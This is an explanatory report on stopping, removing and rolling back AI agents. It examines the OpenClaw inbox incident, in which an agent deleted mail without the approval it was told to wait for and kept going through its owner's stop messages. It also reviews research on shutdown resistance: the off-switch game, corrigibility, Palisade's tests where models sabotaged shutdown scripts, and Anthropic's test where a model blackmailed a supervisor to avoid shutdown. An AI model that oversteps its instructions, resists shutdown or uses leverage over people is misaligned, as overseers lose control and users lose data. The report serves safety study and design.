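# Stopping, removing and rolling back AI agents on personal and enterprise systems

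## What it takes to stop, remove or roll back an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with limited human direction. A user can ask an agent to keep an inbox tidy, and it will read the messages, delete some, answer others and enter a meeting in the calendar without checking back at each step. People run agents on their own computers, and companies connect them to customer records and payment systems. An agent that works unattended needs lasting access to these systems, and it changes them as it works. Closing or deleting an agent, as one would an ordinary program, may leave part of it running, and neither step undoes the changes it has already made.

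Researchers disagree about where ordinary software ends and agents begin. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used products and set four conditions for including one. The product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, be able to write to a computer as well as converse, and handle vague instructions. A tool call is a request from the model to, say, open a web page or run a command. These conditions describe what happens during a task, but removal depends more on what lasts between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) has a more useful definition for this purpose. It calls an agent always-on if it keeps the same identity across restarts, owns durable records that it can change, and uses those records in later actions. An agent that meets these conditions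 qualifies even if it wakes only once a day. An agent that wipes everything between requests doesn't qualify, even if it runs all day, and it leaves much less to remove.

### The parts of an installed agent

The central part of an agent is the runtime, the program that passes input to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. It can be separate from the program the user sees. OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own machines, and one owner could not stop it from her phone. The operating system keeps its runtime, the Gateway, running as a background service. The command-line program and the Mac app are separate programs. The developers' removal instructions, *Uninstall*, include a procedure for users who no longer have the command-line program but whose Gateway is still running.

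An agent's model usually runs on a remote server. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which run this way. Deleting the agent from a laptop does not affect such a model, but the provider can refuse further requests, and the runtime then has nothing to carry out. A local model is a file on the user's own disk, so the user can delete it, but no provider can cut it off remotely.

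An agent's memory holds its notes, its user's preferences and past conversations, often in several copies. Ding and colleagues point out that content deleted from the main store may remain in summaries and search indexes made from it. An agent may also have a task ledger, a record of unfinished work that it uses to resume a long job after an interruption. For example, an agent can carry a half-finished purchase across a restart.

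An agent may also hold access tokens, the digital credentials that let it use an account or service until they expire or somebody revokes them. The account is on another company's server, so deleting the token from the laptop doesn't cancel it. Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a protocol that lets an application use an account without the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, 2013) specifies how an application can cancel its own tokens, for instance when the user uninstalls it, by sending a request to the service. If the user just drags the program to the bin, it has no chance to send that request.

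Schedules and triggers start the agent when nobody is at the keyboard. At least six of the 30 products in the index can start on an event, such as a new email or a database change, and run the task without human involvement. Add-ons connect the agent to more tools, and may be separate programs by different authors, with their own privileges. An agent may also start other agents, called subagents, to do part of its task on the same machine or another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in joint guidance on agents that operators cannot always see these chains of delegation.

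Finally, an agent affects outside systems by sending messages, making payments, deleting files and altering records. These effects aren't part of the agent in any ordinary sense, and an uninstaller can't undo them. Ding and colleagues still include them in their account because somebody has to be able to trace each effect back to the record that led to it.

Removing OpenClaw takes several separate steps. Its uninstaller lists the background service, the stored state, the workspace (the folder of the agent's working files) and the app separately, and the interactive version preselects only the service. A user with several profiles has to delete a state folder for each. If the Gateway runs on another computer, the user must repeat the steps there. These instructions are careful, and better than those that come with many programs, but they deal with software and files on machines the user controls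 and don't include a step for revoking the agent's tokens at outside services.

### How an agent differs from a word processor

A word processor is a passive program. It runs only the steps fixed in its code, and only when a user or another program calls it. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) makes a similar distinction using a payroll program, which "runs once and then goes into a coma, waiting to be called again." An installed agent can start without such a call, at a set time or when a message arrives.

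Restarting a computer may only pause an AI agent. An agent with a task ledger can read the ledger when it starts up and continue the job. A word processor, by contrast, does nothing more to a document after a restart until somebody opens it.

A word processor and an agent also differ in whose property they change. A simple word processor changes files on the user's own disk, where the user can keep a backup. An agent sends mail through one company's servers and edits customer records on another's. The user may have no right to reverse those edits and no copy of the original records.

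The last difference is that an engineer can't tell from an agent's code which action it will take. An engineer can read a word processor's code and say what the save command will do. The core of an agent's runtime is a loop that sends text to the model, receives an action, carries it out and sends back the result. An engineer who reads the loop can tell that some tool will run next, but not which one or on whose account. Even identical prompts can lead to different actions, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note, because the model's output is partly random and because the surrounding text and the outside world change between runs.

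Some of what makes an AI agent hard to stop is also true of ordinary software. A backup script runs every night without anyone starting it, survives a restart and logs in to a rented server with a stored password. Word processors often come with an updater that runs in the background. Computer worms also copy themselves from machine to machine. In 1996, Franklin and Graesser counted computer viruses among software agents and accepted that their definition also covered thermostats. They also noted that users may be unable to call back programs that travel across the internet.

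Much of the difference between an agent and other software is one of degree, but an agent seems distinctive in that its next action can't be read in advance. This affects removal. A specialist with one copy of a worm can usually work out which files it writes and how it spreads, and then clean every infected machine in the same way. Two copies of the same agent, with the same version and settings, may leave quite different residue (whatever still exists or still works after somebody has deleted the agent's program) on two computers because they read different mail. The only list of what to clean up is the record of what that particular copy did, and such records are patchy. Ten of the 30 products in the index show a detailed trace of their actions, and for many of the enterprise products Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether a customer can monitor a single run.

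The loop also affects how a stop has to work. If a user types "stop" into the chat and the runtime passes the word to the model like any other text, whether the agent stops depends on the model's output. Whether models accept being shut down is a question for experiment. A stop that the runtime enforces by refusing to carry out further actions doesn't depend on the model.

### Stop, removal and rollback as separate duties

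Stopping an agent means ending its activity immediately, including queued tasks and the agents it started. Removing it means taking it off a system together with its files, memory, schedules, add-ons and credentials. Rolling back means returning the systems it changed to an earlier state. If an effect cannot be erased, a compensating action has to offset it, as a refund offsets a payment. Deleting an agent does not by itself stop its activity or roll back its changes.

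In an accident at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, an emergency stop halted every copy of a runaway program but did not restore the machines it had crashed. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs that spread across idle machines on a network of more than 100 computers to borrow their processing power. The researchers left a small worm running overnight and returned to find dozens of machines had crashed, some of them behind locked doors. When somebody restarted a machine, the worm took it over and crashed it again. The researchers had already built a separate control program that could send a packet over the network ordering every running worm to stop. Using it ended all worm activity but left 100 crashed machines around the building. There was little to remove, since the worms contained no code for writing to a disk. But no one could restart a crashed machine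 over the network, so somebody had to walk to each one.

Removing an agent can also fail to stop it. Deleting every trace of it from one computer doesn't stop a subagent running on another, or cancel an email the agent has already scheduled with a mail service. The order of removal matters even on a single machine. OpenClaw's uninstaller tries to take down the background service first, and if that fails, it leaves the agent's state and workspace in place.

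Removing an agent can make its actions harder to roll back, because a thorough removal may delete the log of what the agent did. A user who wipes everything in alarm may destroy the only record of what needs repair.

Rolling back an agent's changes without stopping the agent is often wasted work, because the agent can make the same changes again. A rollback can also undo a removal. Restoring a computer from a backup made before the agent was removed brings back the agent, its schedule and its copy of the token. Ding and colleagues describe a subtler problem, in which an agent restored to a saved checkpoint writes its requests again in slightly different words. The outside service treats these requests as new, so a payment made before the restore can go out again.

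The word "rollback" also has two meanings in this field. It can mean undoing what an agent did or restoring the agent itself to good behaviour. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise developers to build in two separate controls, interruption while a task is running and reversibility after it has finished. The same guidance also recommends rollback mechanisms that return a system to known-good agent behaviour, which repair the agent but don't restore a record it deleted from a customer database.

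Evidence on how well products meet these duties is thin, though it is strongest for stopping. Twenty of the 30 products in the index have a documented way to pause or stop an agent. Four products that act autonomously (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) have no documented stop. On some enterprise platforms, an administrator can't stop one misbehaving agent without stopping every agent or withdrawing the whole deployment. Staufer and colleagues used public information as of the end of 2025 and ran no tests, so some products may have a stop that isn't documented, and the documented stops may not reach subagents.

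The only figure on rollback is a count of research. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 27 offer a rollback mechanism. This measures what researchers have worked on and gives little direct information about products. Ding and colleagues argue that rollback is needed where an agent keeps records that have consequences. They consider the objection that rollback is rare because most of what an agent stores is disposable, such as a wrong preference that the user can overwrite, but they accept it only for short-lived or harmless records. This also seems a sensible limit on the duty to provide rollback. Reversing a change of font doesn't require a formal procedure, but an agent with permission to delete mail or pay invoices should have one.

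### Who can use these powers

The user, the administrator, the provider and the state may each have some power to stop, remove or roll back an agent, but they can reach different parts of it.

A user can close the program, delete it and revoke tokens for their own accounts. In a company, the administrator controls the devices, accounts and permissions, and can do the same for everyone at once and block the agent's network traffic, often without the users' agreement. At home, the user and the administrator are usually the same person, who may not know what a background service is.

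The provider, the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, controls whatever runs on its own servers. It can cut off a remote model or end a hosted agent, and it may be able to change an installed one through an update. It has no general right to delete things from a customer's computer. Often there are several providers, because one company makes the model and another builds the agent around it. HubSpot, for example, supplies the platform for its Breeze agents, which run on OpenAI's models, and its business customers configure them. Staufer and colleagues observe that the platform cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use an agent, and that the customer, who is the deployer, cannot inspect the underlying model. In the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, they attribute the difficulty of evaluating agents to this chain, in which no single entity bears clear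 responsibility. This division also makes it hard to say who is obliged to give users a working way to stop an agent.

A state can seldom stop an AI agent directly. Instead, it requires providers to build a stop function, orders a company to withdraw a system, or gives users a legal right to remove one.

The company that runs an outside service, such as a mail host, belongs to none of these groups in relation to the agent, but it is the one that cancels the token and may still have the deleted messages. Every power on this list depends in some way on work that somebody else did earlier. For example, a user can press a stop button only if a provider has built one, and can restore deleted messages only if the mail host has kept them.

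### A mail agent on a home computer

In a hypothetical case, a man installs an agent on his home computer to clear out newsletters and answer routine messages. The model runs remotely, and the runtime has a token that lets it read, delete and send mail in his account. The operating system's scheduler starts the runtime at two every morning if it isn't already running. To deal with several hundred mailing lists, the agent has started a subagent on a rented server. The subagent has a copy of the token, finds the unsubscribe links in his mail and fills in the forms on the senders' websites.

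One evening he notices that messages from his landlord are missing, and he wants the whole thing gone. Each of the obvious steps, taken alone, leaves something behind:

| Step taken | Runtime at home | Nightly schedule | Remote subagent | Access to the mail account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the chat window | Keeps running | Still set | Keeps working | Open |
| Ending the process | Stops until 2 a.m. | Still set; restarts the runtime | Keeps working | Open |
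| Deleting the program | May run on until the computer restarts | Entry remains, with nothing to start | Keeps working | Open |
| Revoking the token | Keeps running | Still set, but the mail job fails | Keeps running, without the mailbox | Closed, at once or when the token expires |

Ending the process stops the agent for only a few hours. Deleting the program seems more final, but the subagent still has its copy of the token and keeps using the user's mailbox from another machine, which he may have forgotten about. Revoking the token is the only step that cuts off access from both computers. If the subagent had received its own token, the user might have had to find and revoke that one too.

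Revocation may also take time. Some services look up every token in a database, so a revoked token fails at the next request. Others issue self-encoded tokens, which a server can check without consulting a shared record. According to the developers' guide *Revoking Access*, these services can only refuse to issue new tokens and wait for the existing ones to expire. The guide therefore favours extremely short lifetimes. If his mail host's tokens last an hour, the subagent could keep its access for up to an hour after revocation.

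To stop the agent fully, he has to revoke the token, end the process, delete the schedule entry and shut down the subagent on the rented server. If left running, the subagent could keep submitting forms for the links it has already collected. To remove the agent, he also has to delete the program, any add-ons, the memory folder, which may contain passages from his mail, and anything the subagent stored on the server.

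None of this brings back the landlord's deleted messages. They may still be in the mail host's trash folder, and he can restore them until the host empties it. He can't recall the replies that the agent sent in his name, so the compensating action is to send a correction. He can rejoin the mailing lists by hand if he knows which ones the subagent left. The runtime's log, in the memory folder, lists the deletions and replies, and the subagent's log, on the rented server, lists the unsubscribe requests. He needs to copy both logs before he deletes anything.

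## OpenClaw: an agent its owner could not stop from her phone

Something similar to the hypothetical example of the mail agent on the home computer happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete. It began deleting them, and she could not stop it from her phone. OpenClaw is an open-source project whose first code dates from 25 November 2025. Less than three months later, it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub (Willison, 2026). It also spread in China, where some people later paid to have it removed.

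### How an owner commands OpenClaw

The Gateway, OpenClaw's runtime, holds the connections to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It needs a computer that stays on, which in Yue's case was a Mac mini. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway (daemon) runbook* (2025), a supervising program restarts the Gateway after a fatal error.

The owner therefore needs no special app. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that on WhatsApp, the Gateway joins the owner's account as a linked device, as a browser does with WhatsApp Web. A message typed on the phone goes through WhatsApp to the Gateway, which converts it to a standard format and passes it to the model. The model then goes through the usual loop of calling tools and receiving results until it has nothing more to do. OpenClaw's developers call the whole sequence a run.

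By default, the Gateway accepts control connections only from the computer it runs on. For access from elsewhere, OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* recommends a virtual private network or, failing that, a tunnel over SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer. An owner who has set up neither can reach the Gateway only through the chat when she is away from that computer.

### The inbox incident

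Yue had run the same workflow for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, and it had worked well enough that she ran the agent on her real one. She asked it to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." Another post by Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot.

The screenshot shows the agent running commands on her mail without waiting. One included a comment describing a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands continued, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026)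 quotes a message she sent the agent afterwards, saying she couldn't get it to stop until she had killed all the processes on the machine.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The commands mention the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover some of the emails.

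All of this comes from Yue's posts and screenshots. PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that none of it was real, and CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that no session logs or developer post-mortem are public. But her account, including the exact words that failed to stop the agent, matches how the software worked at the time, which is a fairly good reason to believe it.

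### How the agent may have lost the instruction

Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026) explains that when messages and tool results from a long session begin to fill that window, the software condenses the older history. A later version adds that recent messages stay intact and the full conversation remains on disk. Compaction changes only the text that the model receives next.

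According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction to wait for approval was lost in the process. The model would then have had the instruction to clean up an inbox but not the instruction to ask first. The toy inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of successful tests would not have exposed the problem.

This explanation is plausible, but it is her inference. She observed only the commands and that her messages failed to stop the agent. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports the link to the size of the inbox as her belief. A model can also disregard an instruction that is still in its context. The agent later wrote that it had violated her rule and that it wouldn't happen again, but it wrote this in reply to her complaint, so it is poor evidence of what was in the context during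 the deletions. The promise was also only text in a conversation, so a later compaction could lose it too.

Compaction can explain why the deletions began, but it is a much weaker explanation for why her messages didn't stop them, because those messages were the most recent part of the conversation.

### Why her messages did not stop it

OpenClaw already had a stop command that worked from a phone. The Gateway compared each incoming message with a short list of stop words and, if the whole message matched one, ended the run without involving the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a later code change, shows that the list previously contained "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". Owners could also send "/stop", which ended the current run, cleared the messages queued behind it and stopped any subagents the run had started. Matching ignored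 capitalization but allowed no extra words, so "STOP OPENCLAW" did not match, and the developers' tests at the time required that "stop please" not match either.

The Gateway treated any other message as ordinary chat. According to OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of the queue documentation in a project derived from OpenClaw, the Gateway by default held messages that arrived during a run until the run had ended, then gave them to the model together. If Yue had a version from those weeks with the default settings, which she has not confirmed, her order to stop was held while the deletions continued, and the model may not have received it in time to stop them. Nothing here suggests that the model resisted being stopped, a separate possibility that researchers have studied in experiments.

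An owner could also choose a setting called "steer", in which the Gateway added a new message to the current run once the current tool call had finished. The model would probably have stopped after receiving "STOP OPENCLAW", but stopping would still have depended on the model's response. The wait could also have been long. The comment about looping suggests the agent may have written a script that deleted messages in a loop until none were left. The whole loop would count as one tool call, so the model would not have received the new message until the loop ended.

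Yue finally stopped the agent through the operating system, which can end a process even if the model and the Gateway don't respond. But unlike "/stop", the command that shuts down the Gateway has to run on the host computer, according to All Things How. A supervising program may also restart the Gateway afterward. Yue's agent was answering messages again after she had killed every process, so either she or the computer had restarted it.

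Ending a process abruptly can also do damage. *CVE-2026-35667* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of software vulnerabilities, describes another chat command, "!stop", in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.24. The command killed processes without letting them shut down in order, which could corrupt data and skip security-related cleanup.

### What OpenClaw changed afterwards

The developers added to the list of stop phrases in version 2026.2.24, which OpenClaw (2026) dates to 25 February, two days after Yue's post. The additions include "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The code change does not mention Yue, but both phrases are hers word for word. The first draft of the change still included a test that "do not do that" should not stop the agent, but the release notes list it as a stop phrase (OpenClaw, 2026). The release also recognises stop words in other languages and allows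 exclamation marks in stop phrases. Three of Yue's four messages would now end the run, and the other was a question.

Even with a longer list of stop phrases, "Stop, those are the wrong emails" does not end the run, because the Gateway accepts a stop phrase only when it is the whole message. If it accepted one anywhere in a message, "remind me to stop at the bank" would also end the run. OpenClaw's current instructions, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, have added "halt" and removed "wait", which people often type without meaning to cancel anything. OpenClaw's web control page has a stop button, which does not depend on wording, but a phone away from home can usually reach that page only through the private network or tunnel.

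OpenClaw also changed how it handles ordinary messages. The OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) of 2 May announced steering as the default, so a message sent during a run now normally reaches the model before its next decision. OpenClaw's *Command queue* specifies that tools already running finish first. On an explicit stop, by contrast, the Gateway cancels the queued work and then the active run, so that nothing in the queue can start in between.

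An explicit stop also remains in force after a restart. This became more important in September, when OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) began resuming eligible interrupted tasks after a restart, so restarting the Gateway to stop a task may no longer stop it.

The instructions still have one weakness, which is that the owner must sometimes depend on the model to stop a command. A command that the agent has started in the background can keep running after the run ends, and OpenClaw tells owners to end it by asking the agent to run a kill command.

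### Whether this was the user's mistake

In a reply on X that PC Gamer reproduced, someone told Yue that the agent would have stopped if she had just said "stop". Judging by the code before the change, that is right. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", meaning that success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident.

Her critics could add that she gave the agent the power to delete mail and relied on a chat message to keep it from using that power. OpenClaw had a stronger control, an approval mode in which the runtime checks commands against a list of permitted ones and asks the owner about any others. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 list fixes to this mode. The check still applies after the software condenses the conversation, but it protects the mailbox only if the owner leaves mail commands off the list.

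It seems fair to hold Yue responsible for trusting the agent with her real inbox so soon, but not for missing the right word to stop it. OpenClaw takes orders in everyday language, where "STOP OPENCLAW" has only one meaning. A person watching her mail disappear won't look up a list of accepted phrases, and if someone who works on AI safety didn't find the right one, many other owners won't either. An emergency stop is meant for people who have already made a mistake, so that mistake is a poor excuse for the stop failing.

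People install such agents to work unattended, so it doesn't help much to say that she should have stayed at the computer. Goldman quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who praised an agent that does eight hours of work while its owner sleeps. Several of the practitioners Goldman interviewed thought that agents still needed close supervision. If they are right, owners need a way to intervene from anywhere.

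### What a usable stop must do

The stop has to work from a distance, even when the agent's own software has failed. Every message from Yue's phone passed through the Gateway, so if the Gateway had hung or lost its connection, the correct stop word would have failed too. A separate small program on the Mac mini could accept a stop from the phone, shut down the Gateway and keep it from restarting. The provider should supply this program ready to use, because owners can't be expected to set up a private network during an emergency. The program would have to check that the request came from the owner, or strangers could use it to interrupt her work. As a last resort, an owner can revoke the agent's token on the mail host's website.

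A stop command must also take priority over the agent's other work. The runtime has to recognise it before it enters the queue, refuse further tool calls, and end the call in progress after giving programs a few seconds to close their files. The reply on X advised Yue to repeat "stop" if several tasks were queued, but one command should be enough. According to OpenClaw's own description, one command does stop a single conversation's run, queue and subagents. The description doesn't mention scheduled jobs or other conversations, so an owner also needs a command that halts the whole agent.

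Finally, the owner needs to confirm that the activity has ended, and cannot rely on the model for this. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that the agent wrote "Stopped", then immediately began a new task and kept running commands. Support called this a critical bug. A stop button can also mislead, as another Cursor user reported in *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*. The user had the agent start a command that waits for 300 seconds, pressed stop, and found that the operating system was still running the command.

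A stop should therefore be confirmed by checking the running processes afterward. OpenClaw's reply to "/stop" includes the number of subagents it has stopped, but an owner also needs to know what is still running, including background commands, and whether the runtime could not reach a subagent on another machine.

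## Experiments on whether models accept being shut down

Yue's agent probably kept deleting mail because the runtime held back her order to stop, not because the model resisted it. A stop order can also fail after it reaches the model, if the model carries on with its task or interferes with the shutdown. Researchers call this shutdown resistance. Some predicted it on theoretical grounds long before anyone could test for it, and since 2025 several groups have looked for it in commercial models.

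### Why an agent might avoid a shutdown

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it is more likely to reach the goal that way. Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. If the robot works out that it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a fear of death or an instruction to protect itself.

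An agent may not choose to stay on even when doing so would help it achieve a goal. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. A robot sent to fetch coffee may lose more by blocking its off switch against its owner's wishes than by failing to bring the coffee, if it gives weight to those wishes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to mathematical results by Turner and colleagues, who find that staying on is the better choice for most of the goals an agent could have. Developers don't pick a model's goals at random, so a result about most possible goals is weak evidence about any particular model.

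### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of whether a robot will let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It has three options: act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait, giving her the chance to press the off switch. The robot tries to maximize the value to her, but it doesn't know U exactly.

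Acting immediately is worth E[U], the probability-weighted average of the possible values. If the robot ignores the human, the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). If it waits and she judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), because she keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0.

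Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 70% and −20 with a probability of 30%:

- Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring to the human: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human knows something it doesn't. If she presses the switch, that is evidence that the action would have done harm.

If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly stops it 20% of the time, then acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth only 8 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch for the human's benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

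Human error alone doesn't overturn the result. If the human makes the wrong decision about the uncertain action 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.2 × (−20) = 4.4, still well above the value of 1 from acting at once. The robot would do better by acting at once only if she were wrong more than about 46% of the time. The danger comes from combining a fallible human with an overconfident robot, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that designers leave agents suitably uncertain about what people want. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful.

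The result assumes that the robot aims to benefit the human and treats her decision as evidence of what would benefit her, and that she knows enough to judge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a case where each side sees only part of the situation, and proves that the AI may then have an incentive to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. An installed agent is often in this position because it may have read hundreds of messages that its user hasn't. The result also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

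The game shows when accepting a stop is rational, but it can't predict how often a language model will accept one, because developers don't build these models to calculate U before each action.

### Proposed remedies and their limits

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It also must not deceive them, must repair a broken shutdown button or at least report the fault, and must preserve their control over any new agents it creates, which would include subagents.

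They tried to build this behaviour into the agent's utility function, the score that the agent tries to maximise, by rewarding it for shutting down after somebody presses the button. The size of that reward is hard to get right. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance of the programmers pressing the button. Misleading them lowers the value of the agent's work by 1 but cuts that chance to 10%. If shutting down is worth 4, honesty is worth 7 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) and deception is worth 8.5 (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4). If shutting down is worth 20, the agent gains by provoking the programmers into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something harmful.

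A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives in this example, but an agent that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to keep it working. Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their requirements. They write that it is easy to make a simple agent shut down when a button is pressed, and that the problem starts when an agent is capable enough to consider ways around the button.

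An agent may also learn from past interruptions to avoid future ones. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and brings it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner would rather have the boxes brought in.

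Some learning methods avoid this bias if the designers treat the interruption as an action forced on the robot. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the robot will take the best available step next, even if a human then forces a different one. Sarsa, another common method, uses the step the robot actually took, so interruptions distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change corrects this. Their proof for Q-learning requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, and they assume that the designers have chosen the right rewards. An installed agent's model usually stays fixed during use, so this remedy applies mainly to the provider's training.

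The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a theorem that Thorstad sets out. Under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, an agent that has a preference between what happens if its shutdown button is pressed and what happens if it isn't will reliably try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it doesn't rank these outcomes at all. This differs from indifference because a small bonus doesn't settle the choice. Somebody who is indifferent between two identical banknotes will take the one that comes with an extra penny, but somebody who can't rank a career in law against one in music won't choose law because it pays a penny more. Thornley would train an agent to have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. The agent would then try to do good work for as long as it ran, but wouldn't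 give anything up to run longer.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with a version of the off-switch game. It pairs each possible act with an instruction to shut down or continue, and requires the agent's preferences about the task to be independent of its preferences about shutdown. Thorstad objects that technical remedies for the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that the safer agents do their tasks less well.

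Only the model's developer can apply these remedies, so a user can't add them to an agent already on her computer.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, gave models a series of basic maths problems and a computer on which they could run commands. After the third problem, the models received a warning that the computer would shut down when they requested the next one. They could use commands to interfere with the shutdown.

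For its first results, in May 2025, Palisade ran the test 100 times per model, explicitly instructing each model to allow the shutdown. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown in 12 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models complied in every run with this instruction.

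Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later tested thirteen models. Thorstad reports that they counted a model as resisting if it answered further questions after it should have shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers included an instruction to comply with shutdown in the user's prompt, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when they clarified that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2% when they added that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

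A few words in the prompt thus made a very large difference, and the same words worked much better on some models than on others. Results also didn't carry over from one model to its successors. The Grok models in the first round always complied with an instruction to allow shutdown, but Grok 4 usually didn't. Changes in the test may explain some of that difference.

Thorstad considers this weak evidence that future models will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The study used a single task in which nobody could come to serious harm, and in his view one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the resistance. His reading is fair for the runs in which models were instructed to comply. But someone who installs a mail agent is unlikely to tell it in advance how to treat a shutdown. Unless the provider has done so, the runs without an instruction are closer to that user's situation, and in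 those runs three models resisted nearly every time.

### The dispute over the cause

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposed that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour. The prompt included instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, but didn't make clear which took priority. In a similar test, they told Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini that shutdown took priority and how to comply with it. Thorstad reports that this eliminated the resistance, even when the researchers added that a more capable system would replace the model. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 500 times with each of the other two models.

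Rajamanoharan and Nanda also moved the shutdown request to the end, after the model had submitted its answers. All three models then complied every time, which is hard to explain if they had a strong drive to survive. In some earlier runs where Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning included the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle. They concluded that the test showed a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and gave little evidence of a model pursuing its own agenda. They didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation or claim that their wording would work in every setting.

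Palisade agreed with much of this. One of its researchers said the group had never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive, and thought it came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. The researcher disputed that clearer instructions fully solved the problem, since Palisade's strongest wording had not eliminated the behaviour in every model. A determined experimenter can also find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so finding one doesn't explain when the behaviour will return.

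The results of Anthropic's own tests are harder to explain by an unfinished task. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Claude 4 was given fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models Anthropic tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have the same priorities. The researchers suspected a combination of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the scenario. The plot is contrived, and a model that treats a scenario as a possible test may behave differently in ordinary use.

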